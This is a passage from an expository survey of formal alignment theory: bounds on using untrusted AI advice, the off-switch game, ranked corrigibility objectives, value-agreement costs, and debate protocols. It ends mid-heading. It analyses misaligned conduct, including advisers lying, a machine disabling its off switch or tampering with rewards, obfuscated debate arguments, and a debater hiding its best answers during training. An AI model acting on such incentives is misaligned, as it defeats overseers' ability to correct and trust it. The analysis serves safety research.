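This approach is attractive for alignment because it offers a formal way to use a capable adviser without trusting it. Suppose a developer can pay 1 a day for people to review a system's outputs, or 100 once for a safeguard that permanently replaces the reviews. The developer asks the system how long the project will last. With λ = 0.5, the developer never pays more than three times the least it could have paid if it had known the project's length in advance, even if the system lies. The proof does not depend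 on the system's motives, and unlike in a debate, nobody has to challenge the system's claims.

So far, this use is mostly a proposal. Zhao and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2026 and found no guarantee that holds unconditionally for a particular language model. The closest formal work comes from economists, who study a single decision and measure the worst average payoff instead of a ratio.

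*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models an adviser who is aligned with a known probability. An aligned adviser reports honestly, while a misaligned one can say anything, and the decision-maker prepares for the most damaging message. The best response is to accept moderate reports and replace extreme ones with the nearest report in a *trust region*. Like the range of days in the ski problem, this region limits how far the adviser can push a decision.

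For example, suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and an aligned adviser's estimates of its probability are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The decision-maker has no other information and wants to minimise the squared error of her own estimate. The paper's equations then give these trust regions:

| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Reports accepted as they are |
|---|---|
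| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even if the adviser is 90% likely to be aligned, the decision-maker should treat a reported probability of 99% as 76%. An aligned adviser rarely has grounds for such an extreme report, whereas a misaligned one would always send extreme reports if the decision-maker believed them.

Advice can be useful at much lower levels of trust when there are more possibilities. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of ten places and an aligned adviser knows which. If α is at most 10%, a misaligned adviser can choose its lies so that every answer is equally likely wherever the fault is, which makes the answers worthless. Above 10%, the adviser names the true place too often for lies to make the answers worthless. Dworczak and Smolin prove that α above one half is always enough if information is useful to the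 decision-maker at all. Knowing α is a strong assumption, though, and the ski rule doesn't need it.

A developer can also limit how many cases the advice affects. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a doctor who gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each treated needlessly. If 40% of patients need treatment and the doctor can't tell which, it is best to treat nobody and earn 0. Suppose some attribute splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and an AI tells the doctor what share of each group needs treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, so the doctor treats that group and earns 0.4 per patient on average. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI claims that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody else does. This matches the known total of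 40%, so the doctor can't detect the lie, treats the larger group and loses 0.6 per patient on average.

If instead only 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1% of them, the AI can cause needless treatment for at most 1% of patients. The possible benefit is equally small. Fudenberg and Liang show that when most patients in a group clearly do or clearly don't need treatment, the doctor can gain more in the best case only by risking proportionally more in the worst case.

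Engineers have built related safeguards for machines that act over many steps. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a trained controller act until its own estimates of future reward indicate that a fallback controller, which is known to reach the goal, should take over. A later paper with the same title (2026) tests this on a motor that must swing a pendulum upright. A well-trained controller succeeded in 77% of runs and scored −341, while the fallback always succeeded but scored lower, at −373. A conservative version of the combination always succeeded and scored −215. With a poorly trained controller that never succeeded alone, the combination still always succeeded and scored about the same as the fallback.

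Experiments with language models show how following advice without such limits can go wrong. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner that took a small language model's advice at nearly every step earned an average reward of 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for a learner that never asked for advice. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that capable language models follow malicious advice even though they can judge the proposed actions. Its remedy extracts the recommended action from the advice, has a separate model estimate the result, and produces a baseline action for comparison. The separate model is not given the adviser's arguments. This makes persuasion harder, but it does not put a fixed bound on the loss, because the estimate can also be wrong.

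### A fallback and a measurable cost

The skier can always rent for another day, but an overseer may have no fallback that is as safe or sacrifices as little. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery controller takes over when a simulated robot is in danger of falling. With poor recovery controllers, one walking robot had about three times as many falls as with ordinary training and could not learn its task. The pendulum test had a reliable fallback, but the conservative combination used it for 88% of its actions even with the well-trained controller.

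People are the obvious fallback for an AI agent, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that they cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends adjusting their involvement to how risky and reversible each action is. If no person can do the task, the only fallback may be to leave it undone. A fallback also has to start before the harm is done. Zhao and colleagues point out that a monitor can limit only harm it observes and actions that are still reversible.

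The ratio requires a measurable loss and an OPT above zero. In many safety problems, the best possible outcome involves no harm, so OPT is zero and any harm makes the ratio infinite. A theorem then has to allow a fixed amount of loss instead. A guarantee of staying within three times OPT also offers little reassurance if the loss is irreparable.

A bound on measured cost also doesn't limit how much V is lost. In the review example, the developer counts only the money spent on reviewers and safeguards, so the ratio leaves out the harm from any harmful outputs the safeguard misses. An adviser could recommend buying the safeguard because it misses those outputs, and the developer would still pay no more than three times the minimum.

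### Advisers that plan ahead

An adviser that plans across rounds is not a problem if the rounds are separate and λ stays fixed. Over ten independent seasons, for example, the skier's total cost is at most three times the total OPT, because the bound holds in each season whatever the forecasts are. Problems arise when advice in one round affects later rounds.

This can happen when the skier trusts the adviser more after each correct forecast. Suppose she starts at λ = 1/2 and halves it each time. After five correct forecasts, λ is 1/64 and her robustness has gone from 3 to 65. If the adviser then forecasts a short season before a very long one, she pays 6,499 instead of 100. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns how much to trust each of several experts. It can reverse the advice of an expert who is always wrong, but it can only give less weight to an expert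 who misleads some of the time. If an adviser first lies in the most important round, such a method would have no earlier lies to learn from.

Advice can also change the problems that come later. Zhao and colleagues consider a chain of decisions in which each one determines the next problem. Suppose each of two early decisions can multiply the lowest achievable cost of the next problem by five. A final decision with a ratio of 3 can then cost 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 times the original OPT. The last algorithm still meets its guarantee, because the guarantee only compares its cost with the lowest achievable cost of the problem it was given.

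Some theory covers many rounds of decisions. *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice* (Christianson, Handina and Wierman, 2022) studies advice that may be adversarial on a sequence of decisions, with a penalty for switching from one decision to another. *AdaSwitch* (2025) handles irrevocable actions that may affect later periods, but the forecast arrives before the process begins, so the forecaster, unlike an AI system that people consult repeatedly, cannot respond to what the decision-maker does. Zhao and colleagues list errors that depend on earlier decisions, including strategic errors, as an open problem.

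## Whether a machine lets people switch it off

An off switch protects people only if the machine lets them use it. A machine that maximises a fixed score has a reason to interfere, because it can't add to its score once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would benefit from leaving the switch alone.

### The game

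The machine is considering one action, whose true utility V it does not know. It has three options:

- **Act:** it bypasses the person and obtains V.
- **Switch itself off:** it obtains 0.
- **Wait:** it tells the person what it wants to do. She either allows the action, which gives V, or switches the machine off, which gives 0.

In this model, the machine tries to maximise V itself rather than a proxy reward, but it has only a probability distribution for V. The person knows whether the action would be good for her, although she could not have written down V in advance.

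Without the person, the machine can do no better than the larger of E[V] and 0. A person who judges correctly allows the action exactly when V is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(V, 0). Whatever V turns out to be, max(V, 0) is at least V and at least 0. Therefore

E[max(V, 0)] ≥ max(E[V], 0),

and the machine never loses by waiting. It strictly gains if it thinks V could be positive and could be negative, because waiting then avoids some bad actions without giving up the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

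For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 6 on average, because she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

Now suppose she errs with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

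This falls below 2 when e exceeds 0.4, and the machine then prefers to act. The threshold equals the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, a machine that favours acting defers only to someone who errs less often than the machine would alone.

The person's choice must also depend on V. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, so the machine would do better to act and would have no reason to preserve the switch.

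### What makes the machine defer

In this model, the machine defers because it is uncertain about V and confident in the person. A machine that is certain an action is worth 10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by waiting, so it acts if she has any chance of erring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine sometimes should not defer; for example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

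They also study a person who errs more often when less is at stake. She allows the action with probability

p(V) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V/β)),

where e is here the base of natural logarithms and a higher β means more mistakes. At β = 5, she misjudges an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. If the machine's belief about V is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it gains from waiting, compared with its best choice alone,

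σ² × E[p′(V)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the machine).

The first term is how strongly her decisions follow V, multiplied by the machine's uncertainty. The second is the loss the machine would expect if she overruled it at random. If her decisions ignore V, the slope p′ is zero and only the loss remains.

Learning shrinks the first term. The table assumes a normally distributed belief with mean 2 and a person with a fixed error rate, as in the earlier example.

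| Standard deviation of the machine's belief | Gain from waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the machine acts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.07 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.0002% |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first sends the machine a message about her preferences, and the machine estimates V from it. The machine never disables its switch if she is fully rational. Otherwise, it leaves the switch working only if it remains uncertain about V.

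### Machines with wrong beliefs

One objection is that a machine that keeps learning about V will eventually stop deferring to any real person. This does little harm if the machine's beliefs are accurate, since the action in the last row of the table is bad only about three times in 100,000. The danger comes from a machine that is sure of false beliefs. Even a machine that knew exactly what people value might need the switch, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the person may know a fact about the world that the machine lacks.

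Suppose the machine in the first example believes that the action is good with probability 0.99, when the correct probability is 0.6, and its owner errs 10% of the time. It expects 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from waiting, so it acts. The owner then gets 2 on average, instead of the 5 she would get if it waited. If the machine gives no probability to a negative V, even seeing her reach for the switch will not change that belief. But a wrong prior alone does not cause this failure, because a machine that believed she never erred would lose nothing by waiting.

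Designers might respond by making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that it strengthened the incentive to wait but lowered the value the machine produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They recommend representing uncertainty accurately, which is sensible but still requires the designer to find a good prior.

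The machine can also misjudge the person. If it thinks she errs half the time when she really errs 5% of the time, it acts, and the owner gets 2 instead of the 5.5 from waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for policies that work for a whole class of human behaviour. If the designer is sure only that her error rate e is at most 0.3, waiting is worth at least 3, so a machine that plans for the worst case still waits. If e could be as high as 0.5, the same machine acts.

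A more serious limitation, which they concede, is that the person is the only source of information in the game. If the machine could disable the switch and then run a test of the action that is right 90% of the time, doing so would be worth 5, while waiting for a person who errs 20% of the time is worth 4. Asking her after the test would not help, because the machine's chance of error would already be lower than hers, at 7% after a good result and 14% after a bad one. A capable machine will usually have other ways to learn, so uncertainty about V is not enough by itself to stop it from disabling the switch.

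In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, a talk at a UK AISI conference, Nayebi (2025) objects that an uncertain machine may manipulate the evidence, for instance by drugging people so that they report satisfaction. In the game as stated, the machine would gain nothing by doing this, because changing a report does not change V and a machine that knew it had tampered would discount the report. The objection applies if training rewards the machine for the reports themselves, or if its model of people does not account for tampering.

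### Five ranked objectives

Another approach is to make the machine defer to people regardless of what it believes about V. In 2015, Soares and colleagues called a machine *corrigible* if it shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes to meet these demands with five separate objectives.

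| Objective | Score in one round |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
| U₂, access to the switch | Minus any change in the estimated chance that the switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a list of side measures, each between 0 and 1 |
| U₅, the task | V, which must lie between −B and B |

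The machine maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0 that satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,
α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the smallest penalty other than zero that U₄ can give.

In the earlier example, B is 10. If c is 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 0.1 meet all the conditions. With these weights, waiting instead of acting raises the deference term by 14. It lowers the truthfulness term by at most 8, the impact term by at most 3 and the task term by at most 2, a total of 13. U₂ cannot fall, because waiting never disables the switch. The machine therefore always waits. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and chooses a message with no side effects when one is available.

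The proof does not require the machine to be uncertain or the person to be competent. With these weights, the machine waits even for a person who is always wrong, although waiting is then worth −4 to the owner and acting is worth 2. This follows almost directly from rewarding the machine for waiting. The theorem adds exactly how large that reward must be.

An obedient machine can still do harm, as Nayebi proves with a person who always says yes to an action worth −2. The design guarantees an average V of at least 0 only if shutdown does no harm on average and the person is vigilant, meaning that she switches the machine off whenever she should expect the action to be worse than shutdown. Both approaches therefore depend on human judgement, but Hadfield-Menell's machine overrides a person it considers unreliable, while Nayebi's obeys her.

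Nayebi argues that a single reward could not achieve this, and proves that no single reward stream meets all five demands in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, one action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. But the five ranked objectives also add up to one number per round, and the theorem about them assumes that this number stays within fixed limits. Part of the difference between the two results therefore comes from allowing reward tampering only in the first. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had also described agents that satisfy all five demands, and a case where such an agent was still less corrigible than people would like.

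### Learned objectives and longer runs

Real systems would have to learn these scores. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation in one round grows at most in proportion to the errors in the scores and the planning. With the weights above, if the total score is off by at most 0.01 and the planning is perfect, that chance is at most about 9%. The abstract of the July 2025 version describes the errors as mean-squared, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error across all possible situations, which is much harder to verify.

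The guarantee for many rounds has a stricter condition, that the safety margins exceed anything the machine could gain in later rounds. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one round later counts γ times as much as the same reward now. With these weights, the condition requires γ below 1/41. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 when c is 1, and proposes clipping the rewards for larger γ. The limit is actually lower, because the smallest margin is at most α₄ and the four safety weights together exceed 4α₄. Substituting these into the condition gives γ < 1/9. Unless clipping helps, the theorem therefore covers only machines that give very little weight to future rewards.

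A far-sighted machine may have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose γ is 0.9, the machine expects the person to switch it off now, and it could disable the switch for good. If it scores nothing for deference after a shutdown, waiting scores 7 now and nothing more from that term. Disabling the switch loses at most 15 now, but the machine then scores 7 for "waiting" in every later round, for a total of 63 after discounting. The task term is too small to change which option scores higher. A designer could remove this incentive by continuing to credit the machine for deference after a requested shutdown, which resembles older proposals to make machines indifferent to being switched off.

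The theorem also limits how far human control can erode over a run without violations, but the limit is weak. Over 100 rounds, the loss of control could still pass any given level with a probability of at least 99.5%. Successors are covered only because the design assumes that every copy inherits the same objectives.

If an attacker changes those objectives, someone has to check the altered agent. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the demands. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a given program eventually stops, which no general method can determine. In the July 2025 version, Nayebi also claims that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether an agent has any chance of a violation within a limited number of steps. This seems too strong, because an agent could choose random values for the variables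 in a logical formula and misbehave only if the formula came out true. Deciding whether that agent could misbehave would mean deciding whether the formula can be made true, which is an NP-hard problem.

Always waiting would also make an assistant tedious to use. Nayebi's talk suggests training a classifier to recognise actions that need no approval. That would make the assistant more practical, but if the classifier wrongly exempted an action, the machine would take it without asking, which the theorem was meant to prevent.

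### The cost of agreeing on values

Nayebi chose a short list of objectives because of a separate result about communication in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026; first released in 2025). In this model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have private information about M objectives, each scored between 0 and 1. They exchange messages until, with high probability, every pair's estimates of each objective differ by at most ε. The agents are honest, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and have unlimited computing power, but they don't need to start with the same prior.

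Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any method needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. For two agents, the reason is simple. If one knows a number between 0 and 1 and the other knows nothing about it, describing the number to within 1% takes about log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. A thousand unrelated numbers take a thousand times as many. The N² is less secure, because the proof in Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, adds up the cost for each pair of agents, although one broadcast message could inform several pairs at once.

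Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but the bound alone does not show this. Leaving out constants, two agents could agree on a million objectives to within 1% with 6.6 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. The amount of communication becomes impractical if M, the number of objectives, is astronomically large. For example, if each of 2⁶⁰ situations needs its own objective, the agents would need about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. The construction also makes the objectives unrelated, so agreeing on one does not help with the next, whereas human values probably overlap a good deal. Because the model gives ideal agents the worst possible problem, real agreement could take more or less communication than the bound suggests.

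The number of situations, D, can matter more than the number of objectives. For a class of methods in which the agents first reconcile their priors and each bit changes the likelihoods by a limited factor, Nayebi proves a bound of order

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the priors are. With two agents, ten objectives, a million situations and ν = 0.5, this comes to about 20 million bits, compared with fewer than 300 from the general bound. A short list such as the five ranked objectives reduces M but not D. The machine must still learn what counts as truthful or low-impact in every situation it might meet.

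In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth study how a model and a person can reach agreement if both satisfy forms of *calibration*, a weaker demand than perfect Bayesian reasoning. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. The model and the person take turns revising their predictions after seeing each other's.

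Such exchanges can end quickly if each new prediction is calibrated even within the cases where the other party made a particular prediction. When the two predictions differ by more than ε in at least a fraction δ of cases, the new prediction's mean squared error is lower than the other party's by at least δε². The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so disagreement this large can last at most 1/(δε²) rounds. If δ and ε are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, regardless of the number of situations.

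In Nayebi's own comparison, both approaches handle different priors, many agents and limited computing power, but only Nayebi's framework covers several objectives, noisy messages and lower bounds. The results do not conflict, because running a protocol separately for each of M objectives still takes M times as much work. Nayebi also gives a method for ideal agents, but its guarantee is far weaker in practice. For two agents, ten objectives and ε = δ = 0.1, one term alone is 1.28 billion messages before constants.

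The calibration approach is therefore more promising for practical use, provided that people can keep their predictions calibrated during the exchange. Neither approach ensures that the agreed estimate is close to V, because two parties who both lack a crucial fact can agree immediately and be wrong. Nayebi's model also assumes honest messages, so the theorem does not cover an AI system that misreports its estimates.

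## Checking the work of a stronger system through debate

Debate is a method for training AI systems that might not be honest and are more capable than the judge that rewards them. Suppose a language model drafts a long contract and a person scores it. If she cannot check every clause, her score R depends on whether the draft looks correct, while V depends on whether it is correct. Training on R then favours errors that she misses.

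Complexity theorists have studied weak judges and untrusted experts since the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with great computing power tries to convince a verifier with little. The verifier should accept true claims and, whatever the prover does, reject false ones with high probability. For example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and the prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the colours are the same, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in *PSPACE* through such questioning. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them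 takes exponential time.

Shamir's theorem applies only to problems written out in full as mathematics. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that it does not carry over to computations that consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. Adding a second prover who argues the other side removes this restriction.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.

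In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge follows a single line of argument, which each side has steered towards the other's weakest point, and never sees a full comparison of the two places.

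To see how much this could achieve, suppose the judge applies a fixed polynomial-time rule H. Alone, she can settle only what H can compute. If Alice may make one statement x, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions she can check. If Bob may reply with y, Alice can win exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = yes.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE takes this form for some H and a polynomial number of turns. If the judge uses that H to decide the winner, the side with the true answer can always win. The result assumes perfect play. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they accept that only experiments can test this claim.

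### Sixteen numbers and one check

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie in a range. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven from 0 to 15, when there are six. She must give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false count, and Alice must split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves |
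|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 2 and 1 |
| 8 to 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | |

The judge adds some small numbers and then checks whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. A debate about all numbers of up to 400 bits takes 400 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their basic protocol, Alice writes down the value at every gate of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations that computes the answer. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it, which comes to about 23 bits for a million gates.

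They prove that any problem that debate can settle efficiently can be judged by reading only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They put this at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem is, but that figure leaves out a constant factor that depends on the problem. For a circuit with 10¹⁸ gates, the bound is about 63 bits, which is still very little to read, although Alice would have to write out 10¹⁸ values.

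### A flaw that nobody can find

These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To make a true claim about the number of primes of up to 400 bits, Alice has to count them, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2²⁰⁰ steps. No real system could do this, even though the judge's task is easy.

Limits on computing power can also favour the dishonest side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, in which debaters with the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that the honest side could not rebut simply.

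For example, let x be the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can tell from a fast test that x is not prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors, so he has to guess which range to challenge. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice's claim about that range is true and he loses. Each round splits the challenged range into ten, so the debate takes about 300 rounds, and his chance of guessing correctly every time is about 10⁻³⁰⁰. The judge could run the fast test herself in this case, but the problem is serious when only the debaters can tell that a flaw exists.

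### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) prevents this by making Alice write out her whole argument. Her argument that x is prime would need roughly 10³⁰⁰ steps, so she could never finish it.

In the model, the task is a list of instructions that takes T steps, some of which require human judgement. One example is a review of research on caffeine and learning, in which someone must decide whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice and Bob predict what people would say, and only the judge asks them.

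If people always answer a given question the same way, the game has three moves:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob either accepts them all or names one step that doesn't follow from the steps it uses.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person if necessary.

The honest side always wins, with work proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer does not grow with T, so an argument with 10,000 judgements needs no more human answers than one with ten.

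People often disagree, so the main version of the protocol uses probabilities. At each judgement, Alice states how likely a person is to say yes, for example 3/4 for "this study is flawed". The two sides then combine random numbers, so that neither controls the result, and use the total to pick yes or no with that probability. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people that question and compares the share who say yes with Alice's probability.

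This version requires that small changes in the judgements have a limited effect on the final result. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of a final yes must change by less than Kδ. The honest side then wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate raises this figure. The number of human answers needed grows as K².

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use contracts as a motivating example, since a misplaced comma in one has cost millions, but such documents tend to have a large K. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are. If the chance that a person approves each clause falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all of them pass falls from 100% to 37%, so K is about 1,000. The number of answers the protocol needs grows with K², which is about a million here, so asking about every clause once would take fewer. Even at K = 1,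 the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers about the disputed step. The theorem shows that this number need not grow with the length of the task, but it is not useful for planning a study with human raters.

The method also requires an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. It cannot help when a system reaches a conclusion in a way it cannot write out for people to check.

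### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims into parts, but change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, Bob is the estimator, and they play as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
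2. Alice splits the claim into q parts. She also says whether Bob's probability for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the parts.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities fixes the answers to the parts, and these imply an answer for the whole claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
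5. Alice chooses one part, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the end, people judge the last part, and Alice gains or loses by comparing their verdict with Bob's probability for it.

Alice also earns a small amount at the start if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.

In another example with ten ranges, the claim that x is prime is false, and Bob knows that one range contains a factor but not which one. He gives the whole claim a probability of 0% and each part 90%, assuming that exactly one part is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. If people can judge the next part directly and she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the part is true and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Under the old rules, she would have won nine times out of ten.

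A dishonest Bob could abuse this by slightly doubting every part of a good argument. The protocol therefore works only for arguments where small doubts about the parts lead to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold at every split the debate might reach.

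Suppose three studies all support a conclusion that needs only a majority of them. An error has to affect two studies to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 1.5. If the conclusion needs all three studies to be right, an error in any one of them overturns it, and ρ is 3. In the paper's own example, two thirds of the studies support a drug and ρ is 4.

The theorem has two halves. If Alice is honest, can answer every part and has a stable argument, she earns on average at least

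1/ρ^(d+1)

over a debate with d rounds, whatever Bob does. If she uses any other strategy, some Bob can hold her average to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, provided that Bob responds to her strategy as well as he can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

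Stability also determines how many debates training needs. With ten rounds of three parts each, a Bob who challenged parts at random would catch a single hidden flaw once in 59,049 debates. With ρ = 1.5, about 58 debates give a useful signal, leaving out constants. But guaranteeing that Alice answers 95% of questions correctly in this example requires demanding conditions. Her argument can be unstable on at most about one question in 8,650, and the same limit applies to questions where it contains a part she cannot answer.

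Bob's work is also much greater than the paper's phrase "comparable effort" suggests. The number of times he may need to run Alice's strategy grows as

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. In the same example, this comes to about 10¹³ runs for each bit of the question. The factor q × 2^(3q) alone is 1,536 for three parts and over 800 billion for twelve, so Alice has to split claims into very few parts at a time.

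The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This makes it less useful but no less safe, because Bob can still defeat false arguments. Mathematical proofs are typical of the correct arguments it rejects, since one bad step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that systems could write such steps in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the less exact claims.

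An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version defines stability through each part's overall probability instead.

### What the proofs leave open

The second half of the theorem uses online gradient descent, a method from online learning. Bob starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice could run a test that distinguishes his estimates from the true answers by more than δ on average, he shifts the estimates slightly to defeat that test. Because the loss is convex, the method's regret bound applies and limits the number of shifts to about 2^q/δ², ignoring constants, or 800 for q = 3 and δ = 0.1. After that, Alice can barely distinguish his estimates from the true answers, so she can gain little from their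 errors.

However, each shift uses the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training can find him. The Alignment Project, a fund run by UK AISI, expects an exponential-time step to be unavoidable. It asks researchers to prove this, or to find natural assumptions under which a faster method exists.

It also raises the problem of how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Five reports that are each wrong 10% of the time are all wrong once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they copied the same source. A system could present many reports that only appear to be independent. The corrected definition of stability partly addresses this, because it requires stability to hold however the errors are related. But Bob must still estimate how likely the reports are to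 be wrong together.

Systematic human error is harder to handle, because the theorems treat human answers as the truth. In the 2023 protocol, a single step decides the debate, and a debater chooses which one. Suppose people misjudge one question in 1,000, and Alice has a correct argument with 10,000 judgements. The judge will wrongly reject about ten of her steps, and a dishonest Bob can win by choosing any one of them. Asking more people doesn't help if they share the same bias. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018, noting that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

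The Alignment Project lists further gaps. Most real arguments contain at least one unstable step, such as the initial interpretation of the question. A debater might deliberately avoid its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them. If no fully correct answer is within reach, the current theorems guarantee nothing about the debate's outcome. The fund would like a definition of honesty weaker than correctness, so that debate could at least return a system's best guess.

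### A person in place of a definition

The 2023 paper contains a reply to an objection Aaronson raised in his talk two years later, that theorems about provers and verifiers need a precise statement to check. Its proofs treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions, so nobody has to define a "clear methodological flaw" if people can recognise one.

This answers the objection for tasks that people could judge step by step with enough time. It does not show that a question such as whether an AI system will remain safe after deployment can be broken into such steps. Someone still has to write the instructions that turn many small judgements into an answer. If those instructions leave something out, the debate will check the wrong thing even if it follows them correctly, much as a robot may correctly maximise an incomplete reward.

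### One system and random checks

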